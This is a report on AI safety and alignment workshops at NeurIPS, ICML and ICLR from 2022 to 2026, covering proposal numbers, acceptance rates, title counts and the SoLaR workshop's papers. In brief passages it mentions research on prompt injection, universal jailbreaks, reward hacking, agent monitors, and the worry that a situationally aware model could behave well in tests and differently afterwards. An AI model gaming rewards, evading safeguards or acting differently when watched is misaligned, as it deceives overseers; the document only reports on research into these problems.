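# Language-model safety and alignment workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025

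## Conference workshops and the few on safety before 2023

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The leading general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which usually meets in December, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in July, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in the spring. Each ends with one or two days of workshops, which are day-long events on a single topic that volunteers propose and run. In 2022 very few workshops dealt with the safety of language models. In December 2024 NeurIPS held about six in one weekend, enough to raise the question of whether they duplicated one another.

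NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the largest conferences in the field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted the main-programme papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS accepted by far the most, with 19,441. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted 12,092, more than ICML (11,268) or ICLR (10,176) over the whole period, though both had overtaken it by 2025. Main-programme papers go through full peer review and appear in the conference's published proceedings, while workshop papers get a lighter review and usually don't appear in any proceedings.

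### From proposal to poster

Organizers apply to run a workshop by submitting a proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) limited proposals to three pages on the event and two on the organizers. Applicants had to name their invited speakers and mark which had already agreed, estimate attendance, and list the reviewers who would read submissions. Sedghi, Lin and their two colleagues wrote the guidance as that year's workshop chairs, whom the conference appoints to choose among proposals. Chairs send each proposal to reviewers for written comments, then decide together using criteria such as topicality and time for discussion, rather than adding up scores. In 2023, NeurIPS recruited 127 of these reviewers, and every proposal got at least three reviews (NeurIPS, 2023). In 2022, the chairs accepted 63 of 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues,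 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*).

The process from application to workshop takes most of a year. *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou et al., 2023) opened applications on 21 April and set deadlines of 31 May for applying and 5 July for decisions. Successful organizers had until 27 October to choose their papers, and the workshops took place on 15 and 16 December. ICLR follows much the same steps at a different time of year. For its 2023 workshops, it took applications until 21 October 2022 and planned to announce decisions on 28 November (ICLR, 2022).

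A successful proposal gets a room, technical support and a few free registrations, but no travel money, and the organizers handle everything else. McAllister and Gal (2023), in *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, advise organizers to send out a call for papers as soon as their website is up, to invite about as many reviewers as they expect submissions, and to set the deadline after the main conference has announced its decisions, so that people can submit papers it rejected. Workshops deliberately set a low bar for acceptance, and some don't review submissions at all. McAllister and Gal estimate that workshops accept between 50 and 90 per cent of submissions, and they suggest that organizers overrule a reviewer who rejects a new and relevant idea because its experiments look thin.

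Most workshop papers are non-archival, which means they do not count as formal publications and their authors may publish the same work elsewhere later. NeurIPS does not publish workshop proceedings, though a workshop can arrange its own. TSRML, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy machine learning, had typical terms. Its organizers hosted accepted papers on their own website, let authors submit them to other conferences or journals, and refused papers already accepted to the NeurIPS main programme. McAllister and Gal recommend four-page abstracts because some computer-vision conferences treat any longer reviewed paper as a prior publication.

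A workshop day lasts seven to nine hours. Invited speakers give talks, authors explain their work beside posters, and a panel takes questions. Organizers are not allowed to give talks at their own workshop. McAllister and Gal suggest at least two hours for posters and 45 minutes for the panel. Some organizers put authors on panels with the main speakers. The Human Centered AI workshop at NeurIPS 2022 invited those with the highest-rated submissions, according to ISPR's *Call* (2022).

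Workshops appeal to researchers largely because they are fast. Researchers can write up a result in late September, show it in December, and hear objections while they can still change course. A paper that the main conference has just rejected can get a second audience at the same meeting. Researchers also meet others working on the same problem, which the conferences treat as a purpose in its own right. Both Lin and colleagues and ICLR describe workshops as a way to bring together people with common interests "to form communities". A workshop gives a new subject a name, a list of speakers and a room before the subject has enough finished papers to fill a conference session.

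The same looseness limits what an outsider can learn from workshops. An accepted workshop paper is better evidence that people are interested in its topic than that its result holds. Workshop papers also rarely enter proceedings, so studies that count published research mostly miss them, and Silva leaves workshops out altogether.

### Safety and FATE

Most of the people and ideas in the workshops described below come from two research communities with different histories. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could escape human control, with catastrophic results. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five engineering problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on a stated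 objective without achieving its purpose), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and robustness when inputs differ from the training data. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, belongs to this tradition.

The other community is known as FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its members study harms that computing already causes, such as discrimination in lending or face recognition, and ask who should be held accountable for them. According to Silva, the field grew out of studies of systems in use, including in health care and web search, and built its own venue, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while FATE researchers look to the institutions and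 historical data behind the system. In the FATE view, alignment first requires deciding whose values the system should serve.

FATE researchers argue that attention to unlikely future catastrophes draws money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion often give them nothing definite to build. Both complaints could be valid. Researchers on both sides also want to see inside opaque models and keep people able to supervise them.

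Safety and ethics research are separate in practice, but the gap is modest. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, sorted them by keyword, and mapped co-authorship among authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links stayed within one group. However, about 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both groups. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected within five co-authorship steps, against 21.5 per cent when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

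The communities also differed in size. Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and found that ethics made up between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers throughout 2020–2025, while safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to only 1.5 per cent in 2023. These shares depend on Silva's definitions, which centred safety narrowly on highly capable systems and placed most work on social bias in language models under ethics. Even allowing for that, people proposing a workshop on responsible or trustworthy machine learning in 2022 had a much larger literature to draw on about fairness and privacy than about alignment.

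### The workshops of 2022

The ICLR 2022 workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning followed an ICML workshop of the same name in 2021. The twelve organizers of the 2022 workshop opened their description with foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks, and gave two language models, BERT and GPT-3, as examples. They invited work on the established topics of fairness, privacy, robustness, transparency and the explanation of bias.

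The papers had even less to do with language. About three of the 28 posters listed on ICLR's official page, *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, were about it. One tested whether adversarial text, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model, still works after being translated into another language and back. The other two were about models that give reasons for their predictions. Most of the rest dealt with fair classification, privacy, and attacks on image classifiers or on models that many devices train jointly. A best-paper award went to a test of how well programs recognize three-dimensional shapes from corrupted scans, according to the workshop's own site at ICLR (2022).

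In December 2022, five of the twelve organizers joined a team of six to run the workshop *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* at NeurIPS. The team presented it as a first attempt to bridge the gap between researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ICLR workshop, which had nearly the same aim a few months earlier.

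The alignment side of the field had its own event on the same day, Friday 9 December. Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organized the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which ran online for seven hours. They divided the subject into four themes:

- robustness, or reliability under attack and in highly unusual situations;
- monitoring, which includes the detection of malicious use and of functions that a model's makers did not intend;
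- alignment, which they described as building models that represent and safely optimize human values that are hard to specify;
- systemic safety, the use of machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by public servants.

The organizers also used prize money to influence what people wrote about. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, they offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how their work related to catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The second $50,000 gave people who normally wrote about image classifiers a reason to address the safety community's concerns.

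NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* covered a broad range of topics. Its programme lists six invited talks, on subjects from robots to editing what a model knows, and none of their titles mentions language models. Of the 133 posters, about a dozen name language models in the title, while more than two dozen contain the word "adversarial". Many of the rest concern detecting unfamiliar inputs, data poisoning or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Some of the language-model posters look central in hindsight. Fabio Perez and Ian Ribeiro catalogued ways to make a model ignore its instructions, a kind of attack that later became a main worry for chat products. Another group traced the internal circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses for one grammatical task. These posters were in the same virtual session as papers on malware detectors and energy pricing.

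The two NeurIPS workshops overlapped, with live sessions starting at 6.45 and 7 a.m. Pacific time. Bo Li co-organized the one on trustworthy machine learning and gave an invited talk at the one on safety. Dawn Song, an organizer of the safety workshop, had helped organize the ICLR event.

The rest of the NeurIPS 2022 programme had little on the subject. The preliminary list by Sedghi and colleagues has workshops on language (reinforcement learning with language, interactive learning, transfer learning) and others on trustworthy robots, algorithmic fairness and shifts between training data and real use. No title combines language or generative models with safety, alignment, trust or responsibility. The safety workshop was online only, so people who had travelled to the conference had an informal social instead, which NeurIPS (2022) listed for anyone "interested in or working on AI safety topics".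 Other conferences also held safety workshops, including IJCAI-ECAI's *AISafety 2022* (2022), a two-day meeting in Vienna that July with roots in systems engineering.

On 30 November 2022, two days before the first NeurIPS workshops, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program that runs on a language model. Questions that a dozen posters had covered, such as whether a model follows instructions, tells the truth or can be tricked, now applied to a product that the public used every day. The release came too late to affect submissions to the safety workshop, which had closed on 30 September, or ICLR's choice of its 2023 workshops, which was due two days before the release. NeurIPS opened workshop applications in April 2023, so proposals could take account of ChatGPT, and it received 167 that year, up from 106. Published research took longer to change. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 160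 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, or from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent of all accepted papers. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted the rise, but Silva's counts cannot separate its effect from that of the wider institutional rise of AI safety, which other writers also date to 2023.

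## Proposals, submissions and attendance, 2023 to 2026

Workshop proposals at NeurIPS rose from 106 to 167 in 2023. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported 204 for the following year in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*. For the meeting due in December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 proposals, of which 454 were valid.

Workshop proposals to ICLR grew faster at first. ICLR received 51 for 2023 (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*) and 103 for 2024 (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*). The 2024 proposals were the first at ICLR to follow ChatGPT's release, which may explain part of the doubling. ICLR received 122 for 2025 (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, *Workshops at ICLR 2025*) and reported 151 for 2026, of which 135 were valid. ICML received about 150 for 2025 and 247 for 2026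 (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*).

The conferences did not add workshop slots as fast as proposals grew, so the acceptance rate fell at NeurIPS and fluctuated at ICLR.

| Conference | Year | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS | 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
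| NeurIPS | 2025 | unknown | 63 | unknown |
| NeurIPS | 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR | 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
| ICLR | 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR | 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR | 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML | 2025 | about 150 | unknown | unknown |
| ICML | 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

The 2026 rates for NeurIPS and ICLR are based on valid proposals only. If every proposal received were included, the rates would be 21 per cent for NeurIPS and 26 per cent for ICLR. ICML's total of 247 proposals also excludes a handful that the chairs rejected on formal grounds or that applicants withdrew.

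The table has no ICML rows for 2023 or 2024, and two of its other gaps can be filled only with rough estimates. For 2025, NeurIPS listed eight workshops in Mexico City on 30 November and 1 December (NeurIPS, 2025) and 55 in San Diego a week later. It received fewer proposals that year than the 477 it received in 2026, which it described as a significant increase, but probably more than 204, since Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou (2025) warned applicants in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* that competition had increased. If so, NeurIPS accepted less than 31 per cent in 2025. For ICML in 2025, about 150 proposals and a programme roughly the size of 2026's would give an acceptance rate near 30 per cent, assuming the venue had as many rooms.

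### What an acceptance rate measures

These rates mostly rise and fall with the number of rooms. ICLR is the clearest example, because its number of proposals rose every year while its acceptance rate fell and then recovered. In 2023 it held workshops over two days and accepted five that ran only online. In 2024 it had one day in Vienna and room for 20 workshops. In 2025 it had two days in Singapore and room for 40. A proposal of the same quality therefore had a much better chance in 2025 than in 2024, despite more competition.

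NeurIPS lost workshop places when it dropped its separate online workshop day in 2023, and regained many by holding the 2026 meeting in three cities. Its acceptance rates for 2026 workshop proposals were 21.5 per cent in Sydney, 25.4 per cent in Paris and 23.6 per cent in Atlanta. NeurIPS told applicants in its call that Paris and Atlanta could each host 9 to 13 workshops a day, which comes to at most 26 over two days. It accepted 26 in Atlanta and 28 in Paris.

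ICML's 2026 chairs, Neu and Paquette, read all 247 proposals themselves and shortlisted about 70. They were confident that every proposal on the shortlist would have made a great workshop, but they had space for only 44 and rejected more than a third of the list.

Reviewing also came under strain. NeurIPS recruited 189 of the 418 people it invited to review in 2024 (45 per cent) and 353 of 1,021 in 2026 (35 per cent). By 2026 it had lowered its minimum from three reviews per proposal to two. ICLR collected 512 reviews from 96 reviewers in 2025, about 4.2 per proposal. In 2026 it had more proposals to judge but collected only 417 reviews from 74 reviewers, about 3.1 per valid proposal. Outcomes near the cut-off have probably become noisier as a result, which is a reason not to read much into any single acceptance or rejection.

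None of the three conferences publishes the topics of rejected proposals, so the number of people who tried to run a safety workshop is unknown. The chairs' remarks indicate some of the popular topics. Salim and colleagues mention many strong proposals on large language models, more than they could accept. At ICML in 2026, the titles of at least 60 submissions, about a quarter, included some variation of "agentic AI". Eight of the 43 titles on the final ICML list mention agents. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for safety or alignment.

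### Counting safety workshops by title

The lists of accepted workshops are complete enough to measure how much space the conferences gave to safety and alignment. The result depends on what counts as a safety workshop, so two counts are useful. The narrow count covers workshops on language models, generative models or agents (AI systems that take actions through tools or software over several steps) whose titles refer to safety, alignment, red teaming, responsibility, trust or security. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour. The narrow count excludes workshops confined to one field, such as GenAI for Health, even though its subtitle includes the word "trust".

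The wide count adds workshops on regulation, evaluation, adversarial robustness, interpretability (how models work internally), fairness and data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data). These subjects all bear on safety, but many people who work on them would not call themselves safety researchers. Both counts exclude workshops confined to one field.

Titles are a crude guide and some cases are arguable. Four rules settle most of them:

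- A title about aligning AI with people counts even if it mentions no type of model, since Pluralistic Alignment would otherwise drop out.
- Representational alignment does not count. It concerns similarity between the internal codes of different models or brains, and ICLR has held a workshop on it every year since 2024.
- A workshop on evaluation or fairness goes into the wide count even if its title also mentions trust or alignment.
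- A title goes into the "doubtful" column if its safety word is a side theme, if it describes a safety measure without using one of the listed words, or if it doesn't make clear that the workshop is about language models, generative models or agents.

The table below shows how the rules apply to each official list, with long titles cut short.

| List | Narrow count | Doubtful | Added by the wide count |
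|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | Multi-Agent Security | Regulatable ML; Backdoors in Deep Learning; XAI in Action; Algorithmic Fairness; Attributing Model Behavior at Scale |
| NeurIPS 2024 | SoLaR; Red Teaming GenAI; Pluralistic Alignment; Responsibly Building Multimodal Foundation Models; Safe Generative AI; Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | none | Regulatable ML; Evaluating Evaluations; New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning; Interpretable AI; Algorithmic Fairness; Attributing Model Behavior at Scale |
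| NeurIPS 2025 | Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models | Lock-LLM; Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI | Regulatable ML; Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle; Mechanistic Interpretability; CogInterp |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Foundations of Language Model Security; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems | Trustworthy AI for Good; Child Safety in AI; PALM | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Can We Trust the Judge?; Evaluation of Interactive Agents; Grounded User Simulation for Model Evaluation; Interpreting Agent Behavior; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Attributing Model Behavior at Scale |
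| ICLR 2023 | none | Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models | Backdoor Attacks and Defenses |
| ICLR 2024 | Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models; Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models | none | Privacy Regulation and Protection |
| ICLR 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment; Building Trust in LLMs | GenAI Watermarking | none |
| ICLR 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | Lifelong Agents; ReALM-GEN | Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems |
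| ICML 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Pluralistic Alignment; Memorization and Trustworthy Foundation Models | Trustworthy AI for Good; Compositional Learning; Philosophy Meets Machine Learning; From Frames to Stories | Technical AI Governance Research; Mechanistic Interpretability; Culture x AI; Combining Theory and Benchmarks |

The two ICLR 2024 workshops clearly fit the narrow count. *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) was meant to cover bias, misinformation and attacks on models. The other workshop's abstract called for foundation models that are trustworthy, robust and aligned with human values (ICLR, 2024).

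Other workshops could be classified the other way. Lock-LLM covers ways to stop people copying or altering a language model without permission, which its organizers call security, though the word isn't in the workshop's title. The Biosecurity workshop covers generative AI and its misuse, but only in one field. Lifelong Agents lists "aligning" between "learning" and "evolving". Without the third rule, the narrow count would include Trustworthy AI Evaluation and Can We Trust the Judge? at NeurIPS 2026 and the fairness workshop at ICLR.

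In the resulting numbers below, the lower figure in a range leaves out the doubtful titles and the higher one includes them.

| List | Workshops | Narrow count | Share | Wide count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 1–2 | 2–3% | 6–7 | 10–12% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 6 | 11% | 12 | 21% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 63 | 1–3 | 2–5% | 5–7 | 8–11% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 3–6 | 3–6% | 11–14 | 11–14% |
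| ICLR 2023 | 26 | 0–1 | 0–4% | 1–2 | 4–8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3 | 15% |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 2–3 | 5–8% | 2–3 | 5–8% |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 2–4 | 5–10% | 3–5 | 8–13% |
| ICML 2026 | 43 | 3–7 | 7–16% | 7–11 | 16–26% |

The ICML shares use the 43 titles that Neu and Paquette list, although they give the total as 44.

### The 2024 peak

Between 2023 and 2024 the number of NeurIPS workshops fell by two, while the narrow count of safety workshops rose from one to six. The additional safety workshops therefore took places that would otherwise have gone to other subjects, at a time when the chairs were rejecting nearly three in four proposals. Almost all of the increase was in workshops on language models, generative models and agents. Workshops on neighbouring subjects, which only the wide count includes, rose from five to six, and three of them (on regulation, fairness and attribution)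 ran in both years.

The share of NeurIPS workshops that met the narrow definition fell after 2024. In 2025 NeurIPS listed more workshops in total, but only one, in Mexico City, clearly met the definition. None of the 55 workshops in San Diego clearly did. None of the six titles from 2024 returned. Adding Lock-LLM and the Biosecurity workshop raises the 2025 count to three, half the 2024 figure. For 2026 NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops, of which three clearly meet the definition and three more are doubtful. Keeping the 2024 share would have required eleven.

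ICLR's clear share was also highest in 2024, but with only 20 workshops on the list, one more or one fewer clear workshop would have changed it by five percentage points. The narrow count stayed at two in 2025, when ICLR doubled its programme.

Several NeurIPS 2025 workshops in San Diego covered safety without naming it in their titles, so the fall in the number of safety titles doesn't by itself show a fall in safety research. The organizers of Multi-Turn Interactions in Large Language Models asked how to prevent a "loss of alignment" over long conversations, and those of Reliable ML from Unreliable Data wanted work on chatbots that users trick into breaking their rules. The Constrained Optimization workshop dealt with how to build safety and fairness requirements into training. Counting by description would find more safety work at the conference than counting by title, but a full recount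 isn't possible because NeurIPS's list has no description for many of the workshops.

By the wide count, the subjects that get their own workshop have also changed. At NeurIPS, interpretability had one workshop in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and three in 2026. Evaluation had none in 2023, one each in 2024 and 2025, and four in 2026. Fairness had one each in 2023 and 2024 and none since. Regulatable ML ran for three years but is not on the 2026 list.

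Safety researchers may have submitted fewer proposals after 2024, perhaps because other venues suited them better, or they may have submitted as many as before and lost out to the surge in proposals about agents. It is impossible to tell which from these numbers, because only the conferences have the rejected proposals.

The missing ICML lists also make the trend uncertain. ICML had at least two safety workshops in 2024. Amazon Science's *ICML 2024* (2024) lists NextGenAISafety on 26 July 2024, and the organizers of Principled Design for Trustworthy AI mention TiFA, from the same meeting, among earlier efforts on trustworthy AI. These two bring the 2024 total at the three conferences to at least ten. The 2026 total is eight, or 17 if every doubtful case is included. Whether safety workshops have become less common across the three conferences since 2024 depends on whether titles like Trustworthy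 AI for Good are counted. At NeurIPS, their share fell on either count.

The eight clear cases for 2026 also include three editions of the same workshop, Agents in the Wild, with the first at ICLR in April, the second at ICML in July and the third due at NeurIPS in December. Trustworthy AI for Good, one of the doubtful titles, is on both the ICML and NeurIPS lists.

### How many papers

The conferences publish very little about the papers their workshops receive. The best general figure comes from ICLR. Sui and colleagues added up the submissions that organizers of the 40 accepted workshops expected in 2025 and got 3,685, or about 92 per workshop. The organizers made these forecasts before their calls for papers had closed. They had a reason to forecast generously, since a workshop that expects high turnout looks like a better use of a room.

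A workshop on evaluation at NeurIPS 2025 received 244 submissions, according to its *accepted papers* page. The organizers accepted 188 as posters, five of which also became talks. The acceptance rate of 77 per cent is well within McAllister and Gal's usual range. A workshop on time series at NeurIPS 2024, which was not about safety, received 99 submissions, according to a description of a later edition that its organizers wrote and ICLR published in 2026.

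A workshop at these conferences might receive around a hundred papers, and a popular one more than twice that. The online safety workshop of 2022, with 133 posters, was already large by this standard. If the six workshops in the narrow count at NeurIPS 2024 each drew the average that ICLR's organizers expected, they received about 550 submissions in total. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it uses an average from another conference and another year, and it counts a paper twice if it was submitted to two workshops, which non-archival rules usually allow.

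Submission counts are even harder to compare between workshops, because a submission can be anything from a short abstract to a full paper, and the mix differs by conference. ICLR required its 2025 workshops to support a track for "tiny papers", which makes it easier to submit something there. NeurIPS also moved its suggested submission date from 29 September for its 2023 workshops to 30 August for 2024 and 29 August for 2026. Since 2023, authors have had a month less to turn a summer's results into a paper, so submissions could have stayed flat between 2023 and 2024 even if interest was growing.

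The official lists give no paper totals for SoLaR, Red Teaming GenAI, Safe Generative AI or any other workshop in the narrow count. The organizers have these figures, and NeurIPS requires anyone proposing a further edition of a workshop to report its past submissions and acceptances. If the conferences published those reports alongside the accepted titles, readers could see which safety workshops grew and which were repeated after they had begun to shrink.

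### How many people

Attendance figures are scarcer than submission figures, and the two clearest come from workshops unrelated to safety. The organizers of the time-series workshop at NeurIPS 2024 reported over 500 participants, and about 1,000 people had used the conference app, Whova, to register their interest. The organizers of an ICLR 2025 workshop on world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, reported more than 1,500 participants.

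Both sets of organizers gave these numbers in descriptions of their next edition, where high attendance is an argument for running the event again. They did not say whether "participants" meant everyone who came during the day or the number present at the busiest moment. The figures are plausible and may be accurate, but nobody outside the organizing teams has checked them. The ICLR 2026 list also includes a forecast of over 400 people for a workshop on the theory of generative models.

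The conference lists give no attendance figures for the safety workshops, including the six held over one weekend at NeurIPS 2024, when the subject took its largest share of the NeurIPS programme. Without these figures, there is no way to check whether the six workshops split a fixed audience or drew a larger one, which anyone claiming duplication would need to establish. Organizers could count the people in the room at three or four fixed times. The average would be comparable across workshops, even if it missed those who came and went.

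Room size is a poor substitute for attendance figures, although NeurIPS and ICLR publish the room for each workshop. The conference assigns rooms in advance from whatever the venue has, so a room's size reflects expected attendance or what happened to be free. At ICLR 2026, room 202 A/B hosted a workshop on logical reasoning in language models one day and the second workshop on world models the next. Agents in the Wild and Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, both in the narrow count, used room 204 A/B on consecutive days. Room size can't show any difference in attendance between workshops that used the same room. How full a room was is also an unreliable measure, because a full room may have left people outside who gave up, and a room almost empty at four in the afternoon may have been full at ten.

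Conference registration is also a poor measure of workshop attendance, because it counts everyone who came for the week's talks, posters and meetings. On 6 December 2025 the NeurIPS venue in San Diego had 29 workshops running at once, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., and on 7 December it had 26. A registered attendee could stay in one workshop all day, visit several, or attend none. Dividing registrations by the number of workshops would assume that everyone chose one at random and stayed there. It would also miss online viewers, whom NeurIPS has tried to reach by offering organizers technical help with livestreams since it moved all its workshops in person in 2023.

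Interest marked in the app can overstate attendance. The time-series workshop's organizers reported that twice as many people marked interest as attended. Marking interest takes little effort, and with nearly thirty workshops a day, people can easily mark several. If the same ratio applied to safety workshops, two events on the same day with a thousand expressions of interest each would have had about 500 attendees each, and many of the same people could have marked both.

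## Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, 2023 to 2025

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) is the only NeurIPS 2023 workshop that clearly fits the narrow count. It ran at NeurIPS in December of 2023 and 2024, then moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal in October 2025. Its organizers wanted to bring together researchers in AI safety and in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE), along with people who work on law and policy.

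### The first edition

Twelve organizers, including Usman Anwar, David Krueger and Su Lin Blodgett, ran the first edition on 16 December 2023. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), they described its purpose as promoting "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety". This is close to the FATE list with safety added. They asked researchers to deal with the risks of language models from the early stages of development, and invited papers from philosophy, law and policy as well as technical work.

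Stanford University and the MINT Lab at the Australian National University also brought safety and FATE researchers together that autumn, on 16 and 17 November, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). SoLaR tried to do this at a large general conference, where people who had come for other reasons could attend.

The six invited speakers covered topics from both communities. Diyi Yang spoke on socially aware language technology and Deborah Raji on evaluating real-world harms, both FATE subjects. Andy Zou spoke on universal jailbreaks, pieces of text that get a model to answer many requests it would otherwise refuse, and Owain Evans asked whether models can reason without writing out their steps. Anton Korinek, an economist, discussed economic disruption. Yejin Choi spoke about privacy and whether one model can serve people with differing values.

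Sara Hooker moderated an hour-long panel of David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. NeurIPS's listing, *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023), names the panelists but does not give a question for them to discuss. Two of them also had papers at the workshop. Bau and his co-authors built a monitor that stops an AI agent when a test on the open internet becomes unsafe. Prabhakaran and his co-authors devised a framework for analysing how training data represent people.

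### A very broad call for papers

A workshop for both communities has to accept what both of them write. In SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024), the organizers listed nine areas:

- security and privacy;
- bias and exclusion;
- how companies develop and deploy models, including their use of crowdworkers;
- safety, robustness and alignment;
- auditing, red teaming and evaluation;
- risks from new kinds of input and output;
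- transparency and interpretability;
- uses for social good, including models for languages with little digital text;
- perspectives from other fields that could inform responsible development.

They also asked for work on economic effects, risk assessment, regulation, and the philosophy of alignment. By comparison, the 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety had four themes, none of which mentioned social bias or labour.

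The papers the SoLaR organizers cited as examples are just as varied. They include a study of data workers in Latin America and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known FATE critique of ever-larger language models. They also include a formal definition of reward hacking and a survey of unsolved problems in alignment.

This list seems to cover almost any paper about the effects or faults of language models. The breadth was probably deliberate, since dropping either side's subjects would have given researchers on that side little reason to submit. It also meant that much of the work SoLaR invited would suit a narrower workshop. In 2024, a paper on red teaming could go to Red Teaming GenAI, and one on conflicting preferences to Pluralistic Alignment, both held at the same conference as SoLaR.

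The organizers divided submissions into two tracks with separate reviewers. The technical track took experiments, algorithms and theory. The sociotechnical track took qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual arguments. The organizers' rule of thumb was that anything suitable for FAccT, or for the similar conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, was suitable here. At least two people reviewed each paper without knowing who had written it.

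Separate reviewers make sense given the complaint that ethical arguments give engineers nothing definite to build. A reviewer who expected experiments would probably rate a lawyer's paper on liability poorly. But neither group of reviewers had to read the other's submissions, so any exchange between them had to happen at the workshop.

Other rules made it easier for outsiders to take part. Papers could be at most five pages long, and the organizers accepted position papers and unfinished work. They refused scientific papers that had already appeared in an archival venue but welcomed non-scientific papers published outside the main machine-learning venues, so a philosopher could present an existing journal article.

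### Papers from different ends

NeurIPS lists 60 accepted papers for the 2023 workshop. The summaries below are based on their abstracts.

In a FATE paper, Messi Lee, Calvin Lai and Jacob Montgomery tested ChatGPT, the only chatbot in the study, for a bias that social psychologists have found in people. People tend to see members of socially dominant groups as more varied than members of subordinate ones. The researchers had ChatGPT write many texts about Americans of different races and genders, then measured how similar the texts about each group were. ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans. It also portrayed women as more alike than men, but these differences were small, and the effect of gender was substantial only for Hispanic Americans. A test that looked only for negative stereotypes could miss this bias, because each text might be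 harmless on its own.

On safety, Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans built a benchmark for situational awareness, a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances. They worried that a model able to tell when it was being tested could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model can judge how it can and cannot influence the world. The other tests whether it can tell which stage a piece of input probably comes from, such as training, testing or real use. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score on the first part by 9 to 21 percentage points and had mixed effects on the second. These results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

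Some papers had no experiments. Meera Desai, Abigail Jacobs and Dallas Card compared language-model training text to an archive. They argued that filtering this text by algorithm is a form of what archivists call "appraisal", deciding what is worth keeping. On this view, removing low-quality pages also involves a judgement about whose writing matters. Ross Gruetzemacher and ten co-authors proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators, because they were concerned that too few kinds of evaluator were testing advanced models and that competition between evaluators could lower standards.

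At least one accepted paper had no obvious connection to responsibility. It described a way to combine language and vision models to solve problems about images.

### Papers that joined the two concerns

Most of the 60 papers would have fitted at a workshop on safety alone or fairness alone. A few, including the winner of the best-paper award, combined both subjects.

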